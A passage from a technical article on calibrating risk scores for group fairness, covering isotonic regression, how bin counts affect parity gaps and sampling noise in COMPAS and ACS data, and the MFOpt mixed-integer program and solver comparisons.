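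In group 1 the rate drops from 0.35 to 0.20, so isotonic regression merges those 40 people at 0.275. That is below the previous bin's rate of 0.30, so the algorithm merges again and gives all 60 people a rate of 17/60, or 0.283. Group 2's rates already rise, so both methods give the same result. Over all 200 people, the Brier score falls from 0.226 for the raw scores to 0.176 with histogram binning and 0.177 with isotonic regression. These figures overstate the improvement from both methods, because the rates were tested on the same people used to estimate them. The drop from 0.35 to 0.20 is about one standard deviation, so histogram binning has probably fitted noise.

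Isotonic regression assumes that risk never falls as the raw score rises, so its estimates are wrong if risk does fall somewhere. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, makes the same assumption but suits small samples. DiCiccio and colleagues prefer a kernel estimate, which averages the outcomes of people with nearby scores and gives closer ones more weight. It needs more data but doesn't assume that risk rises with the score or follows a particular curve.

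### Why accuracy need not suffer

Let $S$ be the raw score, $G$ the group and $c = E[Y \mid S, G]$ the ideal calibrated score. For any other score $f$ that a designer could compute from $S$ and $G$,

$$E\big[(Y-f)^2\big] = E\big[(Y-c)^2\big] + E\big[(c-f)^2\big].$$

The raw score is one possible $f$, so $c$ always has at least as good a Brier score. Ranking people by $c$ also gives the highest AUC that $S$ and $G$ allow, and predicting yes when $c$ is above 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. The guarantee depends on using $G$. A designer who may not use group membership has to give everyone with the same raw score the same new score, and so cannot correct a raw score that is too high for one group and too low for another.

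It also holds only for the true rates, which a designer has to estimate. If a bin has $m$ people from a group and their true rate is $r$, the estimated rate has an expected squared error of $r(1-r)/m$, while the raw score $s$ has a squared error of $(s-r)^2$. With 40 people and a rate of 0.5, recalibrating reduces the expected error only if the raw score is off by more than about 0.08. Separate calibration can therefore make predictions worse for a small group that the model already scored accurately.

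Calibration does not help achieve the other parities. When base rates differ, the groups are still distributed differently over the scores, and by Elzayn and Goldin's identity all of the total unfairness is then imbalance. The groups' calibrated scores may also have no values in common. In the table, group 1 has isotonic scores of 0.10, 0.283 and 0.70, and group 2 has none of these. Until the designer sorts both groups into shared bins, parity holds only because the groups have no shared scores to compare.

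### What coarse bins do to parity

Shared bins can break parity even if every score is exactly right. Suppose a bin holds people with calibrated scores of 0.3 and 0.5. In group 1, 80 percent of the people in the bin have the lower score, and in group 2 only 30 percent do. The outcome rates are then

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.34 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.44 .$$

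The gap of 0.10 is the distance between the two scores, 0.2, times the difference between the groups in the share of people with the higher score, 0.5. After the merger, a judge can predict risk better by using a defendant's group along with the score, which was not true before. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a similar general result, that simplifying a prediction function creates an incentive to use membership in a disadvantaged group against its members where none existed before.

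Benger and Ligett point out that demographic parity and equalized odds still hold after bins are merged. If two groups have equal shares in each of two bins, they have equal shares in the combined bin. If gaps of up to $\varepsilon$ are allowed in each bin, the combined gap can reach $2\varepsilon$. Equal outcome rates may not hold after merging, because the combined bin's rate is an average that depends on the mix of people inside it.

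Their COMPAS example isolates this effect. They gave each of the ten deciles a single reoffending rate, pooled over Black and white defendants, so the ten-bin scale had perfect parity by construction. They then merged the deciles with rates above one half into one bin and those with rates below one half into another. In the upper bin, the reoffending rate was 0.681 for Black defendants and 0.661 for white defendants. In the lower bin, the rates were 0.362 and 0.327. The gaps of 0.020 and 0.035 come entirely from the two groups' different mixes of deciles within each bin.

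If the scores are calibrated within each group, both groups' outcome rates in a bin must lie between the bin's lowest and highest scores, so the gap between them cannot exceed the bin's width. Using 34 bins of equal width therefore guarantees a gap below 0.03. Deciles and other bins with equal numbers of people give no such guarantee, because a bin gets wide where few people have similar scores, often at the top of the scale.

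Coarse bins also hide errors in the scores. If a model overstates risk in the lower half of a bin and understates it in the upper half, the errors cancel and the bin looks well calibrated. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can only reduce the apparent calibration error. A designer can deliberately use coarse bins in this way to conceal discrimination.

### What fine bins do to the measured gaps

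These arguments all favour more bins, but every extra bin leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each rate. Take a bin with 40 people from each group and a true outcome rate of 0.5 in both. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.11 .$$

A worst-bin constraint limits the largest gap in any bin. With 50 such bins, the largest gap averages about 0.28 even though no bin has any real disparity. A designer with a tolerance of 0.05 would almost certainly find a violation and start moving people between bins to fix it.

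Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this happens with most of the common summaries of group disparity, including the largest difference, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. Noise pushes all of them upward, and most strongly when some groups are small. For two groups with true rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and sampling variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, their formula for the variance reduces to

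$$E\big[(Y_1-Y_2)^2\big] = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 ,$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the observed rates. They studied many groups and one metric, whereas a worst-bin gap involves few groups and many bins, but picking the largest of many noisy numbers inflates the result in the same way.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true disparity, and they derived an estimator that subtracts both layers. On the UCI Adult income data, disparities that were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures were not significant under the corrected one. They warn that a false alarm can lead to retraining a model under unnecessary fairness constraints, which will probably make it less useful for every group. Unnecessary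 moves between bins also reduce accuracy.

The calculation assumes that every record is a different person. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated 50,000 records per group, with a lower outcome rate in group 1 at each score. When they added ten people to group 1 with 1,000 records each and higher outcome rates, group 1 had the higher rate over most of the score range. Weighting each person equally, however many records they had, restored the original pattern.

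### COMPAS is too small for fine bins

The COMPAS data contain 6,172 defendants after ProPublica's filters, including 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, according to *Demo*, an example analysis from the fairness toolkit Responsibly. The table gives estimates of the largest gap in reoffending rates that chance alone would produce between these two groups. The estimates assume that the true rate is 0.5 in every bin and that both groups are spread evenly over the bins. The gaps would be smaller if the rates were far from 0.5 and larger if the groups were spread unevenly.

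| Bins | White defendants per bin, all records | Average largest gap | White defendants per bin, 40% test set | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 421 | 0.05 | 168 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 210 | 0.08 | 84 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 105 | 0.14 | 42 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 42 | 0.25 | 17 | 0.39 |

Hsu and colleagues used 50 bins and a tolerance of 0.03 on COMPAS, with 60 percent of the records for fitting. By the same calculation, chance gaps in that fitting data would average about 0.32 in the worst bin, ten times the tolerance, so most of what an optimizer corrects there must be noise. They do advise choosing a tolerance larger than the sampling error for demographic parity, which depends on the size of the whole group. For predictive rate parity, the sampling error depends on the group's size in each bin.

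To reduce the average chance gap to 0.03, a designer using 50 bins would need about 3,500 people from each group in every bin, or 175,000 per group. With ten bins, the designer would still need almost 20,000 per group, but the data include only 2,103 white defendants.

The COMPAS base rates depend on the version of the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) compares ProPublica's two-year file with a corrected one that omits 879 Black and white defendants, all of whom reoffended. The correction lowers the base rate from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants. Scores calibrated on the original file would therefore overstate risk by about nine points on average in both groups, yet would still pass a parity check on that file.

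### How many bins to use

Hsu and colleagues tested MFOpt with 25 to 60 bins on ACSIncome records from all states, using a single random split with more than 500,000 records on each side. A worst gap over 25 bins is not comparable with one over 60, so they converted the re-sorted bins back into continuous scores and measured every solution over the same 100 bins. In the conversion, each person kept the same relative position in the new bin as in the old one. The table gives five of the eight bin counts.

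| Bins | AUC | Outcome-rate gap | Demographic gap | Equalized-odds gap | Solver's optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8712 | 0.145 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 14.8% |
| 30 | 0.8733 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 6.7% |
| 40 | 0.8740 | 0.130 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.8743 | 0.146 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 0.8743 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 2.1% |

As the number of bins grows, AUC rises from 0.871 to 0.874 and levels off at about 40 bins. The fairness gaps show no clear trend. Hsu and colleagues consider 40 bins the best overall choice, but the evidence is weak. Their error margins reflect only the random assignment of people to new bins, not the variation from splitting the data differently. The solver may also partly explain the lower AUC at 25 bins, where the optimality gap (the most by which its best solution could fall short of the true optimum) was far larger.

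The outcome-rate gaps of 0.13 to 0.17 are too large to be due to chance alone if the groups are of similar size. With 2,500 people per group in each of the 100 bins, chance would produce a largest gap of about 0.04. The rest could come from bins with few members of one group, or from the conversion to 100 bins, which was not part of the optimization. In either case, the test provides little evidence about small datasets, where the number of bins matters most.

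Theory gives a rough idea of how the number of bins should grow with the data. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration* gives the squared calibration error of histogram binning as order $K\log(n/K)/n$ for $K$ bins and $n$ records. The information lost by treating everyone in a bin alike shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$. Balancing the two makes $K$ grow roughly as the cube root of $n$, so eight times as much data supports twice as many bins. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, reach the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for a different fairness condition. They require equal predictions across groups among people of equal underlying ability, and cut the ability scale into intervals. Wide intervals group together people of different ability, while narrow ones may contain nobody from one of the groups.

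The cube root of the number of records describes how fast the number of bins should grow. The constant in front of it depends on the data, but the cube root alone is still a useful check. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that cross-validation, which tries each setting on held-out data, picked 14 bins for a calibration task with 5,000 records, where the cube root is 17. The cube root is 13 for the 2,103 white defendants in COMPAS and 79 for 500,000 ACS records. On this evidence, 50 bins are reasonable for national ACS data, while a number closer to the existing ten deciles is reasonable for COMPAS.

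### Bins without members of every group

Predictive rate parity requires every bin to contain members of each group, a condition that Hsu and colleagues call *overlap*. They left ACSEmployment out of their experiments because some of the models they fitted to it failed this condition. They note that a designer could ignore the bins that lack a group, but would then have to explain what parity across the remaining bins means.

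As the number of bins grows, some bins soon have no members of the smaller groups. The filtered COMPAS data include 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. With 50 bins, at least 19 must have no Asian defendant. Even with ten equally likely bins, about three would have no Native American defendant on average. The designer can merge neighbouring bins until each has enough members of every group, but this brings back the gaps from coarse bins. The designer can also leave the small group out of the constraint, but then the constraint doesn't protect that group.

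An unfair model can satisfy parity if the groups' scores do not overlap at all. DiCiccio and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose default scores are all below one half for men and all above it for women. No man and woman share a score, so parity holds whatever the true default rates are. To exclude this case, they add the condition that a person with a higher score must not have a lower expected outcome than someone in another group with a lower score. The rank-order constraint would not exclude it, since it compares bins only within a group. Calibrating the scores within each group would, because each score then equals the person's expected outcome.

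### Separate data for fitting and testing

A model's scores predict outcomes better for its training records than for new people, because the model has already seen the training outcomes. If a designer uses those scores to set the bins, the estimated outcome rates will not hold for new people. Hsu and colleagues fitted a random forest and then MFOpt on the same 60 percent of the records. On ACSMobility data from western states, the re-sorted bins had an AUC of 0.797 on the fitting data and 0.741 on test data, although the two runs may not have covered exactly the same states. They suspect that poor calibration of random forests explains why their results on predictive rate parity varied so much, and they suggest calibrating the scores before running MFOpt.

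Benger and Ligett avoid the problem with out-of-fold predictions. On the California part of ACSIncome, they kept 20 percent of the data for testing, divided the training data into five parts, and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. They then used these scores to calculate 100 equal-sized bins for men and 100 for women. On the test data, yes-or-no decisions built on these bins had gaps in outcome rates between men and women below 0.005 and were 81.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.9 percent for the uncorrected model. The gaps grew when they calibrated on smaller samples, but typically stayed below 0.01 with a tenth of the calibration data. These gaps are for only two very large bins, the selected and the rejected, so the 100 underlying bins may be further from parity.

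### Moving the edges of the bins

A designer can also leave the scores alone and shift the cut-offs. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for any numerical attribute, such as income, that a data publisher wants to release in bins. It requires the group shares in every bin to match those in the whole dataset, which is the same as demographic parity over the bins. Everyone faces the same cut-offs, so nobody needs to know a person's group to assign them to a bin.

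In one example, 16 people are sorted by income, eight from a blue group and eight from a red group. Four equal bins would put three red people and one blue person in the lowest bin. The algorithm instead goes up the list and marks each position where exactly half of the people so far are blue, which happens after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th person. If half of the first six people and half of the first eight are blue, then half of the two in between are blue too. Only the marked positions can serve as cut-offs, because a cut-off anywhere else leaves some bin unbalanced. The algorithm then searches them for the cut-offs that keep the bins closest in size. Cutting after the 6th, 8th and 12th person gives bins of 6, 2, 4 and 4.

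Sometimes exact balance is impossible with more than one bin. This happens when one group's values run lower all the way up the scale, because that group's share of the people counted from the bottom stays above its overall share until the last person. The pattern is common in risk scores when groups have different base rates. Asudeh and colleagues therefore also offer a version that allows a deviation of up to $\varepsilon$, and a fast algorithm that finds a valid set of cut-offs whenever one exists.

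Their method balances group membership in each bin but doesn't account for outcomes. The bin with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 could hold equal numbers from two equally large groups and pass their test, even if the groups' outcome rates in that bin were 0.34 and 0.44.

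## Solving for the re-sorting

MFOpt keeps the cut-offs fixed and moves people between bins, with separate moving probabilities for each group. Hsu and colleagues use optimization to find the re-sorting that changes people's scores least while meeting the chosen parities within their tolerances.

### The program

The unknowns are transition probabilities. For a person of group $g$ in old bin $b$, $x_{bb'}^{[g]}$ is the probability of landing in new bin $b'$. If $x_{34}^{[1]} = 0.2$, a fifth of group 1's members in bin 3 go to bin 4. Each group has its own transition matrix, with a row for every old bin and a column for every new one. The matrix gives the expected size $v$ of each new bin and the expected number $u$ of its members who have the outcome:

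$$v_{b'}^{[g]} = \sum_b x_{bb'}^{[g]} N_b^{[g]}, \qquad u_{b'}^{[g]} = \sum_b x_{bb'}^{[g]} N_{b+}^{[g]} .$$

The formula for $u$ assumes that the people who move have the same outcome rate as the bin they leave. This holds on average if they are chosen at random from that bin.

Let $N$ be the total number of people and $\bar s_b$ the midpoint of bin $b$'s score range. For two groups, the program is

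$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum_{g}\sum_{b}\sum_{b'} \frac{N_b^{[g]}}{N}\,\big|\bar s_b-\bar s_{b'}\big|\,x_{bb'}^{[g]} & & \text{score movement}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{b'} x_{bb'}^{[g]} = 1 & & \text{everyone goes somewhere}\\
& \left|\frac{v_{b'}^{[1]}}{N^{[1]}}-\frac{v_{b'}^{[2]}}{N^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon_{DP} & & \text{demographic parity}\\
& \left|\frac{u_{b'}^{[1]}}{N_+^{[1]}}-\frac{u_{b'}^{[2]}}{N_+^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon_{EO} & & \text{equalized odds, with outcome}\\
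& \left|\frac{v_{b'}^{[1]}-u_{b'}^{[1]}}{N_-^{[1]}}-\frac{v_{b'}^{[2]}-u_{b'}^{[2]}}{N_-^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon_{EO} & & \text{equalized odds, without outcome}\\
& \left|\frac{u_{b'}^{[1]}}{v_{b'}^{[1]}}-\frac{u_{b'}^{[2]}}{v_{b'}^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon_{PRP} & & \text{predictive rate parity}\\
& \frac{u_{b'}^{[g]}}{v_{b'}^{[g]}} \le \frac{u_{b'+1}^{[g]}}{v_{b'+1}^{[g]}} & & \text{rank order}\\
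& x_{bb}^{[g]} \ge 1-\xi & & \text{limit on how many leave}\\
& x_{bb'}^{[g]} = 0 \ \text{ if } |b'-b| \ge w & & \text{limit on how far they go}\\
& 0 \le x_{bb'}^{[g]} \le 1 .
\end{aligned}$$

Each constraint applies to every bin and, where $g$ appears, to every group. The designer sets the three tolerances separately and can drop any of the parity constraints. The program uses the data only as counts per bin, so its size does not depend on the number of people. With 50 bins and two groups, it solves for 5,000 probabilities.

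The objective is to minimize total movement, where each move counts as the share of the population moved times the distance moved on the score scale. If the bins already meet every constraint, the best solution leaves everyone in place. Without an objective, a solver could return any re-sorting that satisfies the constraints, even one that moves many people far from their original bins.

Minimizing movement does not necessarily minimize the loss of accuracy, because it penalizes moving people out of a bin that fits them as much as moving misplaced people the same distance into the right one. Hsu and colleagues considered maximizing AUC instead. Over bins, AUC multiplies the number of people with the outcome in one bin by the number without it in another, which makes the objective quadratic. In their experience, this made good solutions harder to find.

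**The row sums.** Both the preprint and the conference version of the paper print this constraint with the wrong index, as a sum over the old bins $b$ for each new bin $b'$. The text describes it correctly as the total movement out of a bin. The misprint matters to anyone who copies the formula into code. With two bins, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

passes the printed version, because each column sums to one. Its first row sums to 1.5 and its second to 0.5, so half the people in bin 1 would be in two places and half the people in bin 2 would vanish.

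In each bin, at least a share $1-\xi$ of each group's members must stay. Without this limit, a solver could empty a bin of one group, making the denominator of the outcome rate $u/v$ zero. Hsu and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.5. Their text describes $\xi$ as the minimum share that must stay, but their formula uses $1-\xi$. The two are equal at $\xi = 0.5$.

The experiments use a window of $w = 13$, so nobody moves more than 12 of the 50 bins. Without a window, minimizing the objective would slightly favour moving a few very low-risk people to a much higher bin over moving more people a shorter distance. Suppose every score equals the true risk, and a bin of 300 people has an outcome rate of 45 percent but needs one of 40 percent. Adding 75 people with 20 percent risk achieves this and adds $75 \times 0.25 = 18.75$ to the objective, before dividing by $N$. Adding 43 people with 5 percent risk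 also achieves it, but adds only $43 \times 0.40 \approx 17$. The window also reduces the number of probabilities to solve for from 5,000 to 2,188.

The objective measures only distance, so minimizing it doesn't guarantee that risk rises from each bin to the next. Moving low-risk people into a bin to close a gap between groups can pull its outcome rate below that of the bin beneath it, and only the rank-order constraint prevents this.

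The three-bin example used earlier to show a single move can be solved by hand. The medium bin holds 300 people from each group, with outcome rates of 35 percent for group 1 and 45 percent for group 2. If the only parity constraint is predictive rate parity with a tolerance of 0.05, and the bin midpoints are evenly spaced, the constraint can be met by moving 75 people from group 2's low bin to its medium bin, or 75 from group 1's high bin to its medium bin. The optimal plan moves 33 people from group 2 up and 33 from group 1 down, which brings the medium rates to 42.5 and 37.5 percent. This plan moves only 66 people in total because each further person added to a bin changes its rate less than the one before. In the transition matrices, group 2's low row becomes (0.89, 0.11, 0) and group 1's high row becomes (0, 0.17, 0.83).

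### Why outcome rates make the problem hard

Demographic parity divides the new bin size $v$ by the size of the group, and equalized odds divides by the number of people with or without the outcome. None of these totals changes when people move, so both conditions are linear in the probabilities. If two plans satisfy them, so does the plan that averages their shares. A solver can therefore improve a plan step by step without getting stuck short of the optimum. With only these two parities and the movement limits, MFOpt would be a linear program, which standard software solves to the exact optimum.

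Predictive rate parity uses the ratio $u/v$, and both $u$ and $v$ depend on the moves. Suppose there are no movement limits and each group has one old bin with an outcome rate of 20 percent and another with 60 percent. The table shows two plans for filling one new bin and the plan halfway between them.

| Plan | Group 1: people | Group 1: with outcome | Group 2: people | Group 2: with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
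| A, all from the 20% bin | 100 | 20 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| B, all from the 60% bin | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Halfway | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |

Plans A and B both have a gap of zero, but the plan halfway between them has a gap of 0.20. A set of solutions is *non-convex* when, as here, a point between two solutions can fall outside the set. A method that only looks for nearby improvements may then stop at a plan that is better than its neighbours but much worse than a plan elsewhere in the set. The rank-order constraint causes the same problem even if the designer drops predictive rate parity, because it also compares two ratios that both depend on the moves.

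Fixing each bin's range of outcome rates in advance would remove the difficulty. If the medium bin must have an outcome rate between 38 and 41 percent in both groups, the condition becomes $0.38\,v \le u \le 0.41\,v$, which is linear, and the groups' rates can differ by at most 0.03. Ranges that rise from bin to bin without overlapping would also guarantee the rank order. But the ranges that allow the least movement are not known beforehand, and a bad choice may leave no solution. The method Hsu and colleagues use amounts to a systematic search over such ranges.

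### From ratios to an integer program

Their first step reduces the number of products. Multiplying out the ratios in predictive rate parity multiplies every probability of one group by every probability of the other that leads to the same new bin. With 50 bins that makes $50^3$, or 125,000, products before the window removes any. Instead, Hsu and colleagues introduce the new bin's outcome rate as a variable $t$, defined by

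$$t_{b'}^{[g]}\, v_{b'}^{[g]} = u_{b'}^{[g]} .$$

The two difficult constraints then become $|t_{b'}^{[1]} - t_{b'}^{[2]}| \le \varepsilon_{PRP}$ and $t_{b'}^{[g]} \le t_{b'+1}^{[g]}$, which are linear. The only products left are $t \cdot v$, one for each group and bin, or 100 in all. This step does not change the solutions.

The next step replaces these products with yes-or-no variables. If $t$ must lie between $t_L$ and $t_U$, it can be written as

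$$t = t_L + (t_U - t_L)\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac14 z_2 + \tfrac18 z_3 + \dots + \Delta ,$$

where each $z$ is 0 or 1 and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. With $t$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and three digits, the digits 1, 0, 1 give $\lambda = 0.625$ and $t = 0.45$. The product $t \cdot v$ now consists of a multiple of $v$, terms of the form $z \cdot v$ and a remainder. A product of a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded one needs no multiplication. Four inequalities, which Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming*, give in general form, define it exactly:

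$$v_L z \le p \le v_U z, \qquad v - v_U(1-z) \le p \le v - v_L(1-z) .$$

If $z = 0$, the first pair forces $p = 0$, and if $z = 1$, the second pair forces $p = v$.

Hsu and colleagues drop the remainder, so $t$ can take only values on a fine grid. Their precision setting of $10^{-5}$ requires about 17 binary digits per variable, or at least 1,700 yes-or-no variables for 100 products. Beach and colleagues describe the usual version of the technique, which keeps the remainder and encloses its product with $v$ between linear bounds. For variables between 0 and 1 and $L$ digits, the product is then off by at most $2^{-L-2}$. This keeps every true solution, so any lower limit the solver proves on the objective also holds for the original problem. Without the remainder, the limit strictly applies only to the grid version, though the effect of a grid this fine hardly matters next to a tolerance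 of 0.03.

The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which becomes an ordinary linear program once the digits are fixed. Solvers use branch and bound. They first let every digit take any value between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting linear program. No valid plan can have a lower cost than this solution. They then set one digit to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, solve again, and discard any branch whose minimum cost exceeds that of the best valid plan found so far. Throughout the search, the solver also keeps a proven lower limit on the cost of any valid plan. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the best plan's cost and this limit, as a share of the best plan's cost.

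### Tightening the bounds

The expansion needs limits on $t$ and $v$, and narrow limits make each digit more informative. For $v$, Hsu and colleagues obtain them by minimizing and maximizing the size of each new bin under all the linear constraints, which is a small linear program each time. For $t$ the quantity to minimize is a ratio, $u/v$. They use a transformation that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published in 1962. Take one group and one new bin with size $v$, set $\varphi = 1/v$, and replace every probability $x$ in the program with $y = \varphi x$. The ratio becomes

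$$\frac{u}{v} = \sum_b N_{b+}\, y_{b}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_b N_b\, y_{b} = 1 ,$$

where $y_b$ is the scaled probability of moving from old bin $b$ into the chosen bin. Every linear constraint survives the change. A limit such as $x_{bb} \ge 0.5$ becomes $y_{bb} \ge 0.5\varphi$, and the rule that each row sums to one becomes $\sum_{b'} y_{bb'} = \varphi$. Dividing the solved $y$ by $\varphi$ recovers the probabilities.

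The small program in the paper's appendix lacks this scaled row-sum equation. Implementing the program as printed still gives valid limits, because leaving out a constraint can only widen the range, but the limits will be looser than necessary.

If at least half of each bin must stay in the three-bin example, group 2's medium rate is lowest, at 32.5 percent, when half of its medium bin stays and half of its low bin joins. It is highest, at 55.7 percent, when half of the high bin joins instead. The search range is therefore 0.23 wide instead of 1, which saves two digits at the same precision. The parity constraints can narrow it further. For 50 bins and two groups, the designer solves 400 of these small programs. If any of them has no solution, neither does the full program, so the designer quickly learns that the tolerances for demographic parity and equalized odds are too strict for the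 movement limits.

### How the integer program compared with a local solver

Hsu and colleagues compared two ways of solving MFOpt. They gave the integer program to Gurobi, a commercial solver, and the original ratio form to IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver that improves a plan step by step and can stop at a local optimum. They used eight datasets: COMPAS, a heart disease dataset with sex as the group, and six ACS tasks with 2020 data from California, Oregon and Washington. In each of ten trials they re-sorted a random forest's scores for its own training records, using 50 bins, a tolerance of 0.03 and a limit of ten minutes on a laptop. The table gives averages.

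| Dataset | Optimality gap: integer program | Optimality gap: interior point | AUC: integer program | AUC: interior point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 10.6% | 15.1% | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| ACS Insurance | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| ACS Mobility | 2.2% | 5.4% | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| ACS Poverty | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| ACS Coverage | 7.9% | 79.7% | 0.815 | 0.542 |
| ACS Travel | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.773 | 0.773 |
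| Heart Disease | 3.8% | 26.4% | 0.863 | 0.830 |
| COMPAS | 17.1% | 62.9% | 0.738 | 0.514 |

The interior-point solver does not produce a lower bound, so its optimality gaps are calculated from the integer program's bound. The integer program found a plan with a lower objective value on every dataset. On seven datasets, the reported p-value is 0.001, the smallest the test can give for ten trials, so the integer program did better in all ten.

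On five of the ACS tasks, the lower-cost plan changed AUC by at most 0.0003. The large differences come from ACS Coverage and COMPAS, where IPOPT often failed to converge within ten minutes. Its unfinished plans had high costs and broke predictive rate parity badly, although they still met the other two parities. Hsu and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that the large initial gaps in outcome rates caused numerical trouble. The COMPAS AUC of 0.514 therefore comes from a failed computation and doesn't measure the accuracy lost to parity. It is so close to chance that nearly all ten trials must have failed. A plan that kept half of every bin in place and moved nobody more than 12 bins could hardly lose that much AUC, so the failed plans probably broke other constraints as well.

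The AUC of 0.738 was measured on the records used for training, so the AUC for new defendants is probably lower. The comparison also leaves out the AUC of the original bins, so the AUC lost in re-sorting can't be calculated from it. The remaining gap of 17 percent, which varied by 7.5 points between trials, is in score movement. A plan with up to 17 percent less movement might exist, and its AUC could be higher or lower. After ten minutes, the method had not proved optimality on any of the eight datasets, though Hsu and colleagues describe it as certifiably optimal.

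The time limit matters more when a designer wants to try many tolerances. To map the trade-offs between the parities, Hsu and colleagues solved MFOpt for seven values of each of the three tolerances, or 343 combinations. At ten minutes each, the integer program would have needed 57 hours, so they used IPOPT. The solutions on the resulting map are not guaranteed to be optimal, and any combination on which IPOPT stalled would look worse than it is.

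### What current solvers can do

Some solvers accept the products $t \cdot v$ directly, without binary digits. They use *spatial* branch and bound, which splits the range of a continuous variable such as $t$ into smaller and smaller pieces and bounds the product within each piece. Gurobi has supported such constraints since version 9.0, released in November 2019, according to its release history. Hsu and colleagues found that this option sometimes beat both of their methods. They chose the integer program because more open-source solvers could handle it, and they recommended comparing the methods again once solvers had improved.

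A larger test from the same period favours the direct route. Beach and colleagues compared Gurobi 9.5.1 with several binary-expansion methods on 60 non-convex quadratic problems, including electricity-grid problems, allowing up to eight hours for each. With six digits, their best expansion method of the kind MFOpt uses had a typical solving time of 1,665 seconds, against 21 seconds for Gurobi working directly. Part of Gurobi's advantage came from extra inequalities that it derives from the quadratic structure, which the expansion hides. With these switched off, Gurobi took 175 seconds, still about a tenth of the expansion method's time. The expansion was faster on some problems, including one that it solved in under five minutes and Gurobi had not finished after eight hours. None of the 60 was a fairness problem, and MFOpt has only 100 products. But MFOpt uses 17 digits, while this test stopped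 at six, and solving times rose steeply with each added digit.

Gurobi has become much faster at non-convex quadratic problems since then. On problems that take more than 100 seconds, Gurobi reports that version 11.0 was 5.8 times as fast as the version before it. Gurobi's *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements* reports that version 12.0 was a further 69 percent faster, and Gurobi puts version 13.0 at 2.7 times the speed of 12.0. These gains multiply to a factor of about 26, though each release had its own test set. Version 10.0 also added automatic bound tightening by optimization, the same idea as the small linear programs above. Gurobi's *What's New* gives no separate figure for quadratic problems in version 14.0, released in November 2026, but it reports that general nonlinear problems with integer variables run more than twice as fast as in 13.0, and integer linear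 programs 26 percent faster.

These are the company's own measurements. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* charts results from independent tests by Hans Mittelmann, but those results do not include Gurobi. They suggest that Hsu and colleagues' reason for choosing an integer program still holds for people who use free software. In September 2025, the open-source solver SCIP solved 26 percent of 53 continuous non-convex quadratic problems, while the commercial solver BARON solved 66 percent. Two months later, SCIP solved 55 percent of 240 integer linear problems, and HiGHS, another open-source solver, solved 65 percent. The two collections differ in difficulty, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

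A designer with a commercial solver should therefore try the direct method first, keeping the variables $t$ and $v$ and the tightened bounds, which help either method. The binary expansion is still useful when only an integer linear solver is available.

### Tolerances on group shares add up

The listed tolerance for the solver experiments is 0.03 for all three parities. This is fairly strict for outcome rates, which range from 0 to 1 in every bin, but very loose for group shares, because with 50 equal-sized bins the average bin holds only 2 percent of the population. Suppose group 1 has 3.5 percent of its members in each of the top 25 bins and 0.5 percent in each of the others, and group 2 has the reverse. Every gap is 0.03, so the plan meets the constraint even though 87.5 percent of group 1 and 12.5 percent of group 2 are in the upper half of the scale. Equalized odds has the same weakness.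 A designer concerned with who scores above some cut-off needs much smaller tolerances for these two parities, or a constraint on the total share above the cut-off.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the designer picks a few thresholds and requires the same share of every group to fall at or below each one. The groups may differ elsewhere on the scale. The paper uses the method to predict quantities such as a crime rate, but it carries over to any score. The thresholds could be the points where decisions change. The constraints don't apply to outcome rates.

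Their method gives each person the value $y$, from a fine grid of possible scores, that minimizes

$$\pi_s\,(y-f)^2 + \sum_m \lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf{1}\{y \le z_m\} ,$$

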